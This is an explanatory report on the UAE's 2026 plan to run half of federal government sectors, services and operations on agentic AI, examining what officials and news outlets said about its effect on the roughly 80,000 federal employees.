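# What the UAE's plan to run half of government on AI agents means for its civil servants

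## The April 2026 plan and the workforce it covers

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, including Abu Dhabi and Dubai. On 23 April 2026 its Cabinet announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that plans and carries out a chain of tasks towards a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. An AI agent is one such system with a particular job, such as checking tax returns. Officials put the federal workforce at about 80,000 people, and much of what they do now is the kind of work the Cabinet wants agents to do.

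### What the Cabinet announced

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's Vice President and Prime Minister, presented the plan at a Cabinet meeting he chaired and described it as a directive of the President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he said that agentic AI would be used "for autonomous execution and decision-making" and that no other government had used it on this scale. He did not say exactly what half of a government's "sectors, services and operations" amounts to.

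The plan's stated aims are lower operating costs, higher productivity, and faster and more efficient services. The cost aim affects staff most directly because pay is a very large part of federal spending. The federal government spent about AED 68.9 billion in 2025 (a US dollar buys about 3.67 dirhams, or AED), and AED 29 billion of that, or 42 per cent, went on salaries and benefits, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal National Council Reviews Draft Law Approving the UAE Consolidated Final Accounts* (2026). A government can cut operating costs without cutting pay, for example by closing service centres or buying fewer outside services. The April announcement included no savings figure or list of where savings would come from.

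Ministries are supposed to redesign their policies and procedures around what the software can do, which is a bigger job than adding a tool to existing procedures. They will do this in phases, with performance and impact assessed along the way. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Vice President and Deputy Prime Minister, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the taskforce that must carry it out. Sheikh Mohammed also promised training for all federal employees, told them that "people come first", and warned ministers that their appraisals would depend on how quickly they adopted the technology.

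At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved data measures that the plan depends on. One policy makes digital records the official source of core data about government services. Another requires federal entities to collect each piece of data once and then share it securely with each other. An agent can't complete much on its own if it has to wait for someone to email a scanned certificate from another ministry.

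### What an agent does in a government office

The UAE Government (2026) explains agentic AI to the public as AI that can understand a request, analyse information and carry out tasks on a person's behalf, choosing the steps and using the tools available to it. An editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2026) described the difference from a chatbot as a move from "thinking" to "doing".

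A company that wants to hire a worker applies for a work permit at the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation. A chatbot on the ministry's website can tell the company which form to use and which documents to attach. In a conventional office, an employee then opens the file, compares the passport with the contract, checks the company's licence, works out the fee and approves or rejects the application.

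An agent would do this second part. It would read the request, work out what was missing, fetch the licence from another entity's database and compare the contract with the rules. If everything matched, it would take the payment, issue the permit and tell the applicant. If the name on the passport differed from the name on the contract, it would stop and send the file to an employee. This example is illustrative, but it closely follows the official description, in which the agent may take only actions the government has authorised and applicants get "human support when needed".

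For employees, this change differs from the move to online forms, which shifted the typing from clerks to applicants but left the checking and the decisions with staff.

### The federal government and the seven emirates

The plan covers only the federal government. Each emirate also has its own government, with separate departments and staff, and the Cabinet's framework places no duty on those governments. An employee of Dubai Municipality, for instance, works for the emirate of Dubai and so falls outside the plan. Abu Dhabi has a separate, older aim to become the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027, as The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* noted on the day of the announcement.

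The federal and emirate governments are easy to confuse because Sheikh Mohammed is both Prime Minister of the federation and Ruler of Dubai, and Dubai's media office publishes accounts of federal Cabinet meetings. Their finances also overlap, with Abu Dhabi and Dubai together due to contribute about AED 16.5 billion to the 2026 federal budget of AED 92.4 billion.

The federal government has 59 bodies, made up of 22 ministries and 37 independent entities, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *UAE Federal Budget Yearbook* (2026). Responsibilities also move between the emirate and federal governments. The Ministry of Education's budget rose from AED 5.63 billion in 2025 to AED 11.84 billion in 2026, mostly because the ministry took over school operations, and Abu Dhabi raised its contribution mainly to finance the transfer of schools in that emirate. The federal authority for identity,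 customs and ports received another AED 563 million for a transfer of customs inspection. The number of federal staff can therefore change from one year to the next because of such transfers, without anyone being hired or dismissed.

### Who the 80,000 are

The figure of 80,000 comes from the training programme. On 18 May 2026 the Cabinet approved a plan to train 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI. Sheikh Mohammed described them as everyone from ministers to new joiners "across every ministry, authority, and government entity", according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. He had promised in April to train all federal employees, so 80,000 can serve as an approximate headcount. It is a round number, though, and by November officials were speaking of "more than 80,000", Ata (2026) reported in *UAE enlists nine technology companies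 to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*.

For training, the programme sorts these employees into leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. The Cabinet did not give the size of any group, and the groups do not show how many of the 80,000 are teachers, nurses or office workers.

The federal government does not appear to publish a current headcount by entity or occupation. The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR), which sets personnel policy for federal staff, once issued a regular statistical bulletin. *النشرة الإحصائية للموارد البشرية في الحكومة الاتحادية* (2016), the bulletin for the third quarter of 2016, gave statistics on employees of all the federal entities it covered. In the middle of that year FAHR counted 97,891 people in ministries and federal entities. The gap between that number and 80,000 does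 not show that jobs were cut over the decade, because the list of federal entities has changed since then and FAHR may have counted different groups of staff.

A partial breakdown by type of job exists, but only for citizens. An undated Dubai Eye 103.8 report, *Most Emirati employees in government entities are women*, cites FAHR's count of 57,109 Emiratis in federal entities. Of these, 34,714 (61 per cent) held specialist and professional jobs, and 2,421 held leadership and managerial ones. The "specialist and professional" category is too broad to distinguish a physics teacher from an accountant, and the count leaves out foreign staff, who make up roughly a third of the workforce.

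The best official stand-in for a headcount is the pay bill. The federal budget law for 2026, UAE Ministry of Finance's *قانون اتحادي رقم 1 لسنة 2026 في شأن ربط الميزانية العامة للاتحاد* (2026), lists staff pay for each entity, totalling AED 31.66 billion (about $8.6 billion). The following breakdown groups that pay by the kind of work each entity does.

| Kind of work | Entities | Pay in 2026 (AED billion) | Share of federal pay |
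|---|---|---|---|
| Schools and universities | Ministry of Education, UAE University, Higher Colleges of Technology, Zayed University | 12.06 | 38% |
| Police, identity, borders and customs | Ministry of Interior; Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security | 9.76 | 31% |
| Health | Emirates Health Services, Ministry of Health and Prevention, UAE Drug Corporation | 2.94 | 9% |
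| Foreign affairs | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | 1.75 | 6% |
| Everything else | Justice, religious affairs, labour, finance and the remaining entities | 5.15 | 16% |

Nearly half of federal pay goes to entities whose main business is teaching people or treating them. Mainly clerical bodies, the kind that "half of government operations" brings to mind, account for a fairly small part of the wage bill. The exception is the identity authority, which accounts for 12 per cent of federal pay. It handles a huge amount of paperwork in issuing identity cards and visas, but it also employs inspectors at ports. Schools and hospitals have office staff too, but the budget does not separate a school's registrar from its teachers.

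Pay is only a rough guide to headcount. The ministry's yearbook lists AED 23 million to recruit 160 mosque imams, about AED 144,000 each, and AED 9 million in connection with 16 new posts at the Ministry of Community Development, about AED 560,000 each. An entity with well-paid staff will therefore look larger in the table than it is. The Ministry of Defence and the state security service are missing from the table because the budget law gives each a lump sum with no separate line for pay. When the Cabinet approved the training programme, it did not specify whether the 80,000 include police officers and soldiers. If police are excluded, most of the Ministry of Interior's AED 6.11 billion in pay goes to people outside the 80,000, and teachers make up a larger share of the 80,000 than the table suggests.

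Federal entities were hiring when the Cabinet announced the plan. They appointed 5,370 employees in 2025. Gulf Today's *Over 7800 federal jobs await citizens in 2026 says FNC report* (2025) reported that the Federal National Council, the country's advisory parliament, counted 7,842 vacant posts in the 2026 budget and called for initiatives to fill them. Those vacancies equal about a tenth of the 80,000. An entity with many vacancies can cut posts without dismissing anyone.

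### From April to December 2026

Most of what followed the announcement was preparation. In May Al Gergawi briefed Sheikh Mohammed on progress (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*). On 18 May the Cabinet then set out what each ministry had to do and approved a first list of services to convert, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. FAHR also signed a training agreement that month with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

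In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that opened the project's strategy and policy work, according to the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The National Committee for the Agentic AI Project, which organised the workshop, had issued a guide to designing services around agents by early September. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI in government, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities are to build and run their agents. Seventeen partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, joined the platform at the end of that month, and nine technology companies signed up to help with the training.

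Officials have not been consistent about the plan's deadline. In April, Sheikh Mohammed gave the project two years, which means April 2028. The deadline on the government's public information page is "by 2028", which could mean before the year begins or before it ends. On 14 October 2026, the Dubai daily Emarat Al Youm published a report, *عمر العلماء* (Khalil, 2026), in which Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, spoke of delivering half of federal services through agents in the next two years. Taken literally, that moves the date to October 2028. In late November, *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) still described the target as two years away.

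People are probably repeating "within two years" as a slogan without meaning to move the deadline, since no official has announced an extension. Federal entities had a little over sixteen months left at the beginning of December 2026 if the two years began in April. They had about six months more if Al Olama's words are taken literally, and that is a good deal of time for an office that still has to redesign its procedures and retrain its staff.

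## What officials said about replacing staff

Federal officials first spoke directly about replacement in May 2026, about four weeks after the announcement. They said then, and again later, that agents would help employees, not replace them. In these statements, they neither promised that employees would keep their posts nor announced a plan to cut posts.

### April: "People come first"

Along with the promise of training, Sheikh Mohammed said on 23 April that the government was proud of all its employees. He did not say how many people it would employ after the two years. Most of his remarks about AI concerned its independence. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "is no longer a tool" because it analyses, decides and executes. In the official English text from Dubai Media Office, he said AI models can carry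 out a series of actions "without human intervention", then called AI an "executive partner" that would support decisions.

Near the end of the announcement he said "People come first", by which he seems to have meant people in general rather than government staff in particular. He went on to talk about unlocking people's potential and improving their lives. Emirates247's *50% of government services to run on AI in 2 years* (2026) has a more literal translation of his Arabic post on X. There the line is "The main goal will remain the human being", followed by a wish that this human being should build a decent life. A government could put people first in that sense by issuing their permits faster, with fewer employees.

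### May and June: Al Gergawi on replacement

Al Gergawi said on 20 May that AI frees people and does not replace them. He was speaking at the Agentic AI Retreat, a meeting of more than 400 ministers and senior officials in Abu Dhabi. The state news agency WAM reported his remarks, and the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad published the report as *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). He compared an agent to "an additional team member" who carries out tasks exactly as asked. A manager with an additional team member can take on more work, but can also leave the next vacancy unfilled.

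He also said people would have more time for family, entrepreneurship and creativity, and for building new ideas and sectors of the economy. Only part of that is work for a ministry. An employee with more time for family presumably works shorter hours, and one who builds a new business sector may have left government. Al Gergawi did not say whether he meant shorter hours or leaving government, or what would happen to pay.

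The government launched its first four agents at the same retreat and described three of them as help for existing teams. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the procurement agent supports procurement teams, the customer service agent gives service staff quick access to information, and the technical support agent assists technical teams. The description of the fourth agent, for tax auditing, covers faster and better audits but does not mention auditors. In his keynote speech at the retreat, Al Olama spoke of systems capable of "independent thinking, planning, and execution" and of governments that risk falling behind, but the official account of the speech does not mention employees.

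Al Gergawi repeated his point on 19 June to 600 employees of the Presidential Court and his own Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. "Agentic AI does not replace people, it makes them more capable," he said, according to Aletihad's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership's vision* (2026). Gulf News reported the remark as a statement of intent, that agents were meant to enhance human abilities. That is a weaker claim, because a government that intends to keep its staff can later change its mind.

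These employees had more reason than most to want an answer, since both of their employers have set a target of 75 per cent, well above the national one. Haitham Al Rais, secretary-general of the National Committee, presented the ministry's version of the plan and said it would let employees focus on higher-value work. Shamsa Jaber Al Falasi, an executive director at the Presidential Court, said that agentic AI would turn the employee from a "tool user" into a "system driver". In practice, a clerk who now processes files might instead supervise software that processes them, and that work may need fewer people.

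Ohood Al Roumi, the Minister of State for Government Development and the Future, also spoke on 19 June. She chairs FAHR, so any general assurance about federal employment would probably involve her. She said employees and agents would work together "as one team", and urged staff to develop both digital and human skills. Her description implies that some employees would remain, but she did not say how many.

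### August to November: "Human leads, AI enables"

The best-known slogan about the division of work, "Human leads, AI enables", comes from the August workshop on strategy and policy. ANI's report, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, attributes it to Huda Al Hashimi, the Deputy Minister of Cabinet Affairs for Strategic Affairs, but only in a highlighted quotation. The body of the article describes it as the workshop's guiding principle and names no speaker. The slogan puts people in charge of AI but doesn't specify how many officials would be needed to lead the agents.

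On 2 September, Sheikh Mohammed introduced an AI adviser for the Cabinet, which fits the slogan fairly well. Its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and regulations and recommend what to do, according to Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026). Ministers presumably still make the decisions.

Sky News Arabia reported that Al Olama said in October that the UAE was taking a balanced approach to agentic AI, expanding its use while maintaining governance, responsibility and the protection of individuals. The outlet also reported plans for a "control tower" to follow the decisions that agents make. The "individuals" could be applicants whose files an agent handles, in which case he meant protecting them from bad decisions, not protecting civil servants' jobs.

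When the Cabinet approved the full strategy in November, Sheikh Mohammed again wrote about speed and efficiency. His post, which the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reproduced on 25 November, also introduced Mira, a personal assistant that will let people request government services in ordinary language. He said Mira would let people spend their time on their own work instead of government paperwork. The post did not mention the jobs of the people who now handle that paperwork.

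### The change of name in Arabic

Officials appear to have changed their Arabic name for the technology in spring 2026, from a phrase meaning "self-executing and self-leading" to a word meaning "assisting". They have called it "agentic AI" in English from the start.

The evidence for the first name comes mostly from translation. On 23 April Emirates247 translated part of Sheikh Mohammed's post with the awkward phrase "self-executing and driving models". This closely matches the Arabic *dhatiyyat al-tanfidh wal-qiyada* (ذاتية التنفيذ والقيادة), in which *qiyada* can mean either leading or driving. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector* records that Dubai officials used the English equivalent in early May for a separate plan covering private companies. The April post therefore very likely used the Arabic phrase, though a translation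 is weaker evidence than the original.

The second name is *al-musa'id* (المساعد). On 10 June Aletihad used it in a headline about a government workshop and put "Agentic AI" next to it in English, so the two terms clearly referred to the same thing. The word can be an adjective, "assisting", or a noun, "assistant". An Aletihad editorial of 1 July printed it with vowel marks, which rule out the similar-looking word for "assisted".

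| Date in 2026 | Who used the term | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Sheikh Mohammed, in translation | "self-executing and driving" |
| Early May | Dubai government, in English | "self-executing and self-leading" |
| 20 May | Sheikh Mohammed, in translation | "AI assistants" |
| 10 June | Aletihad, on a federal workshop | *al-musa'id* (assisting) |
| 19 June | WAM, in the National Committee's name | *al-musa'id* |
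| 3 September | Al Bayan, on the 50 per cent target | both terms together |
| 25 November | Sheikh Mohammed, in Arabic | *al-musa'id* |

The wording had changed by 10 June, and probably by 20 May. On 20 May, the day of the retreat, Emirates247's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services* (2026) translated Sheikh Mohammed's announcement of the first four agents. The May wording from Dubai concerned a different programme, so it doesn't establish the earliest possible date for the federal change. A WAM report in Emarat Al Youm shows that the new word was part of the National Committee's Arabic name by 19 June. In July and October, Emarat Al Youm carried WAM reports on the ministerial council that Sheikh Mansour chairs, and these also used the word.

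Arabic also has a more literal word for "agentic", *al-wakil* (الوكيل), meaning "agent". The Abu Dhabi technology company G42 used it in a July statement about its work with Microsoft, published in Aletihad's *توظيف وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي في 50% من العمليات الحكومية* (2026). Sky News Arabia also used it when it reported Al Olama's remarks in October. It is not clear from the timing of the official change why officials preferred "assisting".

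Under the new name, the target remained half of government in two years, and the old description stayed in use. Al Bayan used both descriptions in one sentence on 3 September, writing that half of federal sectors, services and operations would move to "assisting" AI models that were "self-executing and self-leading". An employee who sees only the word "assisting" might expect less change than the plan involves.

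### Whether anyone has guaranteed jobs

None of the statements above comes close to a job guarantee, which would have to specify whom it covered and for how long. An example would be a minister's promise that no permanent federal employee would lose a post because of AI before 2030. Al Gergawi's two remarks are general claims about what AI does to people, so an employee whose post disappeared could not cite them as a promise to keep it.

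Al Gergawi's wording also leaves room for the workforce to shrink. If a permit clerk retires and the ministry gives the clerk's files to an agent, the ministry has one fewer post, but nobody has lost a job, so the agent has not replaced anyone in the everyday sense. A government entity could lose posts this way for years without making his statement false.

Officials did not announce a hiring freeze in these statements either. On 20 May Al Gergawi said that training would count towards promotions, appointments and performance evaluation. This suggests that he expected entities to keep appointing people, although "appointments" could include moves within government. The speakers also did not set out a redundancy plan, with a number of posts to cut, a timetable or terms for those leaving.

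Officials came closest to a commitment on headcount when Al Gergawi presented an ambition at the retreat for 80,000 trained employees to produce as much as 800,000 would. The comparison starts from the present workforce, so it does not fit well with a plan for large cuts. But the goal is for output, and he did not promise to keep 80,000 people on the payroll.

The training is modest evidence that the government wants to keep its staff, since it would have little reason to train people it was about to dismiss. But it might also train everyone if it did not yet know which posts it would need.

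### Lower costs and work "without human intervention"

The April announcement listed lower operating costs among the plan's aims. Later that month, the government assigned Sheikh Mansour's ministerial council to oversee AI projects across federal operations, including those meant to make public spending more efficient, according to Dubai Media Office. These aims may conflict with what Al Gergawi said about replacing staff, depending on what officials mean by lower costs.

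If they mean the cost of each service, the government can reduce it without cutting jobs by having the same employees handle more applications. That fits Al Gergawi's talk of multiplying their efficiency. This only works if applications increase. An office can't issue twice as many work permits unless companies ask for twice as many, although it could move the spare staff to other work.

None of the speakers said which kind of saving they had in mind. If officials mean total spending, a serious effort to cut it would probably affect pay, because pay is a large share of the budget. The aim of saving money therefore gives some reason to doubt the assurances about staff, though it does not directly contradict them.

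Sheikh Mohammed's phrase "without human intervention" is compatible, up to a point, with "human leads, AI enables". He was describing what AI models can do, and he did not say that every converted service would run that way. Employees could set the rules, check a sample of decisions and deal with unusual cases. They would then be leading the service as a whole, but an agent would be doing the work employees used to do on each routine file.

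FAHR has already launched a pilot agent that carries out routine personnel transactions for federal employees and answers their legal questions. FAHR's *HR AI Agent* promises "instant, accurate legal consultations without human intervention". An employee who wants to know how much leave the law allows can ask the agent instead of a personnel officer. Whether the officer's post is still needed depends on how much other work there is, such as disputes and cases where the rules are unclear.

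## How news outlets read the plan

In April, officials said a lot about AI and training but nothing about how many people the government would employ. Most news outlets didn't discuss staffing numbers either. The few that wrote about lost jobs relied on outside experts, layoffs at private companies or their own guesses, because the announcement contains no job cuts.

### The post and the official account

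Sheikh Mohammed's announcement reached English-speaking reporters in two versions, which differ on points that matter to staff. The shorter is his post on X, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces in *From the UAE* (2026). In it he gave the target, promised training, and wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time", but he did not mention that the government hoped to save on operating costs or use the phrase "without human intervention". The longer account, from Dubai Media Office, includes both, along with his remark that the government wanted to "fully engage" employees in the change.

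Khaleej Times used both versions. It quoted most of the post and then, under the sub-heading "Training government employees in AI", repeated the official paragraphs on training and the phased rollout almost word for word. It left out the sentence about lower costs. The National's report that day mentioned the lower costs and the training, but did not ask whether the savings would come from pay. Neither paper wrote about the number of jobs.

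Some of the coverage came from state bodies, including the news agency WAM and the Dubai government's Media Office. India's state broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) that agents would carry out routine tasks and make decisions "with minimal human intervention" and that all federal employees would be trained.

### Staff as supervisors of AI

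The business magazine MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the most definite account of what employees would do. Its article *UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI* says the government's training would turn civil servants into "operators and supervisors of AI systems". The magazine saw this as a way to avoid the common problem of governments buying AI but lacking staff who can work with it.

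Officials had not gone that far in April. Dubai Media Office quoted Sheikh Mohammed as saying that training would help employees "manage the largest transformative government project" over the next two years. That describes managing the changeover, which could be a temporary job. The training was to be in generative AI, which produces text and images on request. Learning to draft a letter with a chatbot doesn't teach a clerk to check 500 permits that an agent issued overnight. The magazine's inference that employees would supervise agents was reasonable, since somebody has to deal with the files an agent can't handle, and the Presidential Court's talk of a "system driver" in June fits it well.

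The National offered a similar reassurance in its 20 May editorial, *The UAE is on a journey to see what Agentic AI can do* (2026), which said that humans would "remain at the heart of public service" and would use faster tools. But it also said that an agent can do a job "with minimal supervision" once it has learned how, and if that is right, supervising agents won't take up much of anyone's day.

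Some of the reassuring coverage is about Abu Dhabi's own administration, not the federal government. *We need AI to make government more human, not less* (Al Naqbi, 2026) argued that AI would free the emirate's employees for more complex human tasks, "far from replacing" them. In November, Novinky.cz's *Úřady poháněné umělou inteligencí. Emiráty už dělají první kroky* reported that AI would help officials assess applications while people remained responsible for the final decisions. The article describes a project that Abu Dhabi is preparing with OpenAI, whose first use is in checks on food imports. Abu Dhabi's choices may influence the federal ministries but don't bind them.

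### Redesigned jobs and lost jobs

The National returned to the subject on 29 May with a longer article on how agentic AI would affect services and work. It presented two views about jobs close together, and readers could easily mistake them for opposites.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told The National that within a year or two an agent would be able to do "any task that can be done by a human sitting at a computer". The paper gave emails, forms and spreadsheets as examples and concluded that software would automate many typical white-collar jobs.

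Daley's quoted claim is about tasks, and the newspaper drew the conclusion about jobs. A procurement officer fills in forms and writes emails, but also has to decide whether to believe a supplier who blames a late delivery on the port. If an agent takes over the forms and emails, the ministry might need fewer procurement officers, or it might ask the same officers to check suppliers more closely, and Daley's forecast doesn't settle which.

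His other examples are less bleak for staff than the forecast. He suggested that a chain of agents could prepare a minister's policy brief in perhaps 20 minutes instead of a day, and said humans would still have a role. He also thought governments should do more than replace people with AI in existing offices. They could give each citizen a personal AI "concierge" to deal with every government website for them. This would presumably reduce the number of calls from citizens, but he did not discuss what would happen to the employees who now answer them.

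Nikhil D'Souza, general manager of the Dubai human resources company Nathan & Nathan, expected agentic AI to change workplaces "less through outright replacement of people" than through redesigned roles and responsibilities. He expected employees to increasingly supervise and check the work of AI systems, and judgment and emotional intelligence to become more valuable. He was talking about workplaces in general, and he gives no figures in the article for how many people the redesigned workplaces would need.

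Daley and D'Souza could both be right, because Daley was forecasting what software will be able to do and D'Souza how employers will respond. Agents might become able to do nearly all desk work while employers keep their staff on to check it. How many people they keep would then depend on how much checking they want to pay for. Raymond Khoury, a partner at the consultancy Arthur D Little, gave one reason to pay for a fair amount when he told the paper that public confidence requires leaving some tasks mainly to people.

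The National drew its evidence of actual job losses from companies that had cited AI when cutting staff, including Amazon (14,000 corporate roles) and Standard Chartered (7,000 staff). These cases show that large employers are willing to cut office jobs and give AI as a reason. They are weaker evidence about ministries, which don't answer to shareholders and may see employing citizens as a goal in itself.

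Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, told the paper that its technology already processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. If agents were going to replace civil servants, the first signs might appear there. But the article doesn't specify what those decisions are or whether they led to any job losses, and Presight sells the technology, so the figure is weak evidence either way.

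### Autonomy and oversight

The Decoder, a technology news site, focused on how independent the software would be. Its article, *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents*, lists only Sheikh Mohammed's X post as a source. It reported that the government would train every federal employee to work with AI. It also said that AI systems that make decisions still make errors and can amplify biases in their training data, and that they would face little oversight in a country without democratic checks and "with limited press freedom".

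These are mainly risks to the people whose applications the agents decide. But the remark about the press also matters for reading the coverage of jobs. If Emirati newspapers have limited freedom to criticise the government, the fact that they don't mention redundancies is only weak evidence that nobody inside the ministries expects any.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Its entry *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) classes the plan as a "hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. The entry lists mismanagement, rights violations and disruption to operations as possible harms, but not job losses.

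The monitor labels the summary as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, so quoting it as the OECD's opinion would be a mistake. The entry is based on news reports from 23 April, including the Marginal Revolution post, and adds no independent information about the plan.

### Automation and a small citizen population

In a February 2026 column, two months before the plan came out, Semafor announced that "the bots are officially coming for jobs in the UAE". It was responding to the technology company G42's decision to start "recruiting" AI agents. At the time, the American financial technology company Block was planning to cut 40 per cent of its 10,000 staff and have AI tools take on some of the work. Semafor argued that the UAE sees automation differently because it has only about 1.3 million citizens and 10 million foreigners. On this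 view, a country with so few citizens needs machines to get its work done and to defend itself, whether or not they raise profits.

The column also described how the arrangement would save money. Agents would work somewhat like outside contractors, and G42 would pay their developers according to performance. The company could then use talent from around the world without paying for visas, recruitment and relocation. Because these savings come from not bringing people to the country, the agents could take "jobs" without G42 dismissing anyone. The people who lost out would be foreigners it might otherwise have hired.

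This logic only partly applies to the federal government, where citizens make up roughly two thirds of the workforce. An agent that does a foreign accountant's work reduces the country's need for foreign labour, but if it does an Emirati clerk's work, the government has a citizen who needs something else to do. The column was about a company, and neither version of the April announcement mentions population size.

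### How "half of services" turned into a claim about jobs

Headlines made the target sound bigger before anyone linked it to jobs. Darakchi's *Half of public administration in the UAE will be transferred to artificial intelligence*, from an Uzbek site, refers to half of government services in its first sentence, but "public administration" in the headline suggests the offices and the people in them. The report doesn't predict job cuts. A BeInCrypto headline in the OECD entry, "Dubai Will be Run By AI Agents", dropped the word "half" and named Dubai's government instead of the UAE's. The target was also exaggerated in November, when Gokulan's headline in Gulf News described partners as joining a push to "transform government services", while Faisal, covering the same news, described them as helping to "Run Half Its Government".

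One can follow the change from services to jobs most closely on TokenFeed, an anonymous website that called the plan a "termination notice". The claim developed in three steps:

1. In his X post, Sheikh Mohammed called AI an "executive partner" and promised to train every employee to "master AI".
2. The Decoder kept the "executive partner" but reported that employees would learn to work *with* AI. It also wrote "processes" where the post has "operations".
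3. TokenFeed used the same phrase, "sectors, services, and processes", so it probably worked from The Decoder's article. It described training to work "alongside" the agents, joked that they would need no pension, and concluded that the plan was "in a sense, a termination notice".

None of these steps added a new fact about employment. The last one is a joke about the word "partner", which a reader who saw only that sentence could easily mistake for news.

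A different claim, that half of services will have no people in them, came from the phrase "without human intervention". In the Dubai Media Office account, Sheikh Mohammed used it to describe what AI models *can* do today. Darakchi turned this remark about the technology into a plan for the government by reporting that the new systems *will* perform tasks and manage processes without human intervention. A Project Syndicate commentary, reprinted by Logos Press as *Watch out for AI government*, combined the phrase with "analyses, decides, executes" from the X post, as if both came from one description of the plan.

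In other reports, people stayed involved. Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* (July 2026) covered a government-backed unit of G42 that planned to start putting agents into the federal government that quarter. The company expected the agents to carry out complex tasks with "only limited human intervention". That leaves some work for people, though "limited" could mean anything from one employee per office to one per hundred files.

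The origin of the idea that half of the *jobs* are at stake is less obvious, because it depends on what the 50 per cent refers to. In April it was half of "sectors, services, and operations". By July Circuit was describing the goal as "automating 50% of government operations". *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, an August ANI report that carried the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", described it as half of "operations, services, and tasks", with "tasks" in place of April's "sectors".

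The new word matters because an employee's day is made up of tasks. Someone who reads that agents will take half of the tasks may well conclude that the government will need only half as many people, just as The National went from Daley's tasks to white-collar jobs. It isn't clear whether ANI took the word from officials or chose it. The UAE government's own public information page, *Agentic AI for Government Services*, is worded much more loosely. It requires "the use of Agentic AI in 50 per cent" of sectors, services and operations. A ministry could arguably meet that requirement by having an agent collect the documents for each permit while an employee still made every decision.

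### Which readings the April text supports

The table compares the main readings with the official account of 23 April.

| Reading | Where it appeared | Support in the April text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make decisions and act on them | The Decoder | Strong. The stated aim is "autonomous execution and decision-making". |
| Employees will supervise AI | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Partial. All staff get training, but the text gives them no supervising role. |
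| Roles will change more than they disappear | D'Souza, in The National | Partial. Managers must create "new work mechanisms", with no word on how many posts remain. |
| Software will automate many white-collar jobs | The National | Indirect at most. Lower operating costs are an aim, but the text includes no job cuts. |
| Agents make up for a small citizen population | Semafor, on G42 | None. |
| The plan is a termination notice | TokenFeed | None. |

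The autonomy reading has the best support, but it concerns services, and a service can become autonomous without anyone losing a job. For example, an agent might issue every routine work permit by itself while the ministry moves its permit clerks to inspections.

The plan's aim of cutting operating costs is a better reason to expect job losses than the layoffs at Amazon and Standard Chartered, but The National's May article did not make that argument.

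## What the 50 per cent target implies for the number of posts

Moving half of the federal government's services to agents could affect more or less than half of its jobs, because some services take far more staff time than others. The Ministry of Education, for example, could hand over half of its listed services, including registration and certificates, and its teachers would still teach the same number of lessons. The effect on posts depends on which services ministries choose, how much of the work in each one agents actually do, and whether the government's workload grows in the meantime.

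### What counts as converted

In May the Cabinet restated the target as "at least 50 per cent" of federal services and operations, according to Dubai Media Office, and dropped the word "sectors" used in April. Two days later Al Gergawi gave separate 50 per cent targets for two of the project's five tracks, one for converting government services and the other for converting "institutional operations", with specialised teams for human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit. He ended the speech with a looser version, reported by Aletihad, in which agents would power 50 per cent of "our government work". Only this last wording, taken literally, comes close to describing a share of employees' work.

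Neither these statements nor the UAE Government page on the target includes a rule for when a service counts as converted. The May framework leaves measurement to the federal entities. Each entity forms a team under its minister or head, and the team sets its own targets and indicators. One ministry could count each service once, so that a permit with a million applicants a year weighs as much as one with forty, while another could count transactions. The teams could also differ on how much of a service an agent must do before the service counts as converted.

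Whether the government can reach 50 per cent may depend on which definition it chooses. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, called the figure achievable "if defined as AI-assisted or AI-enabled services", especially for large numbers of simple cases. He thought that problems of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. In the same article, Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC described the redesign of workflows and policies as a multi-year exercise. A minister with less than two years left to meet the target has a reason to prefer Roushdy's looser definition, which also removes the least work from staff.

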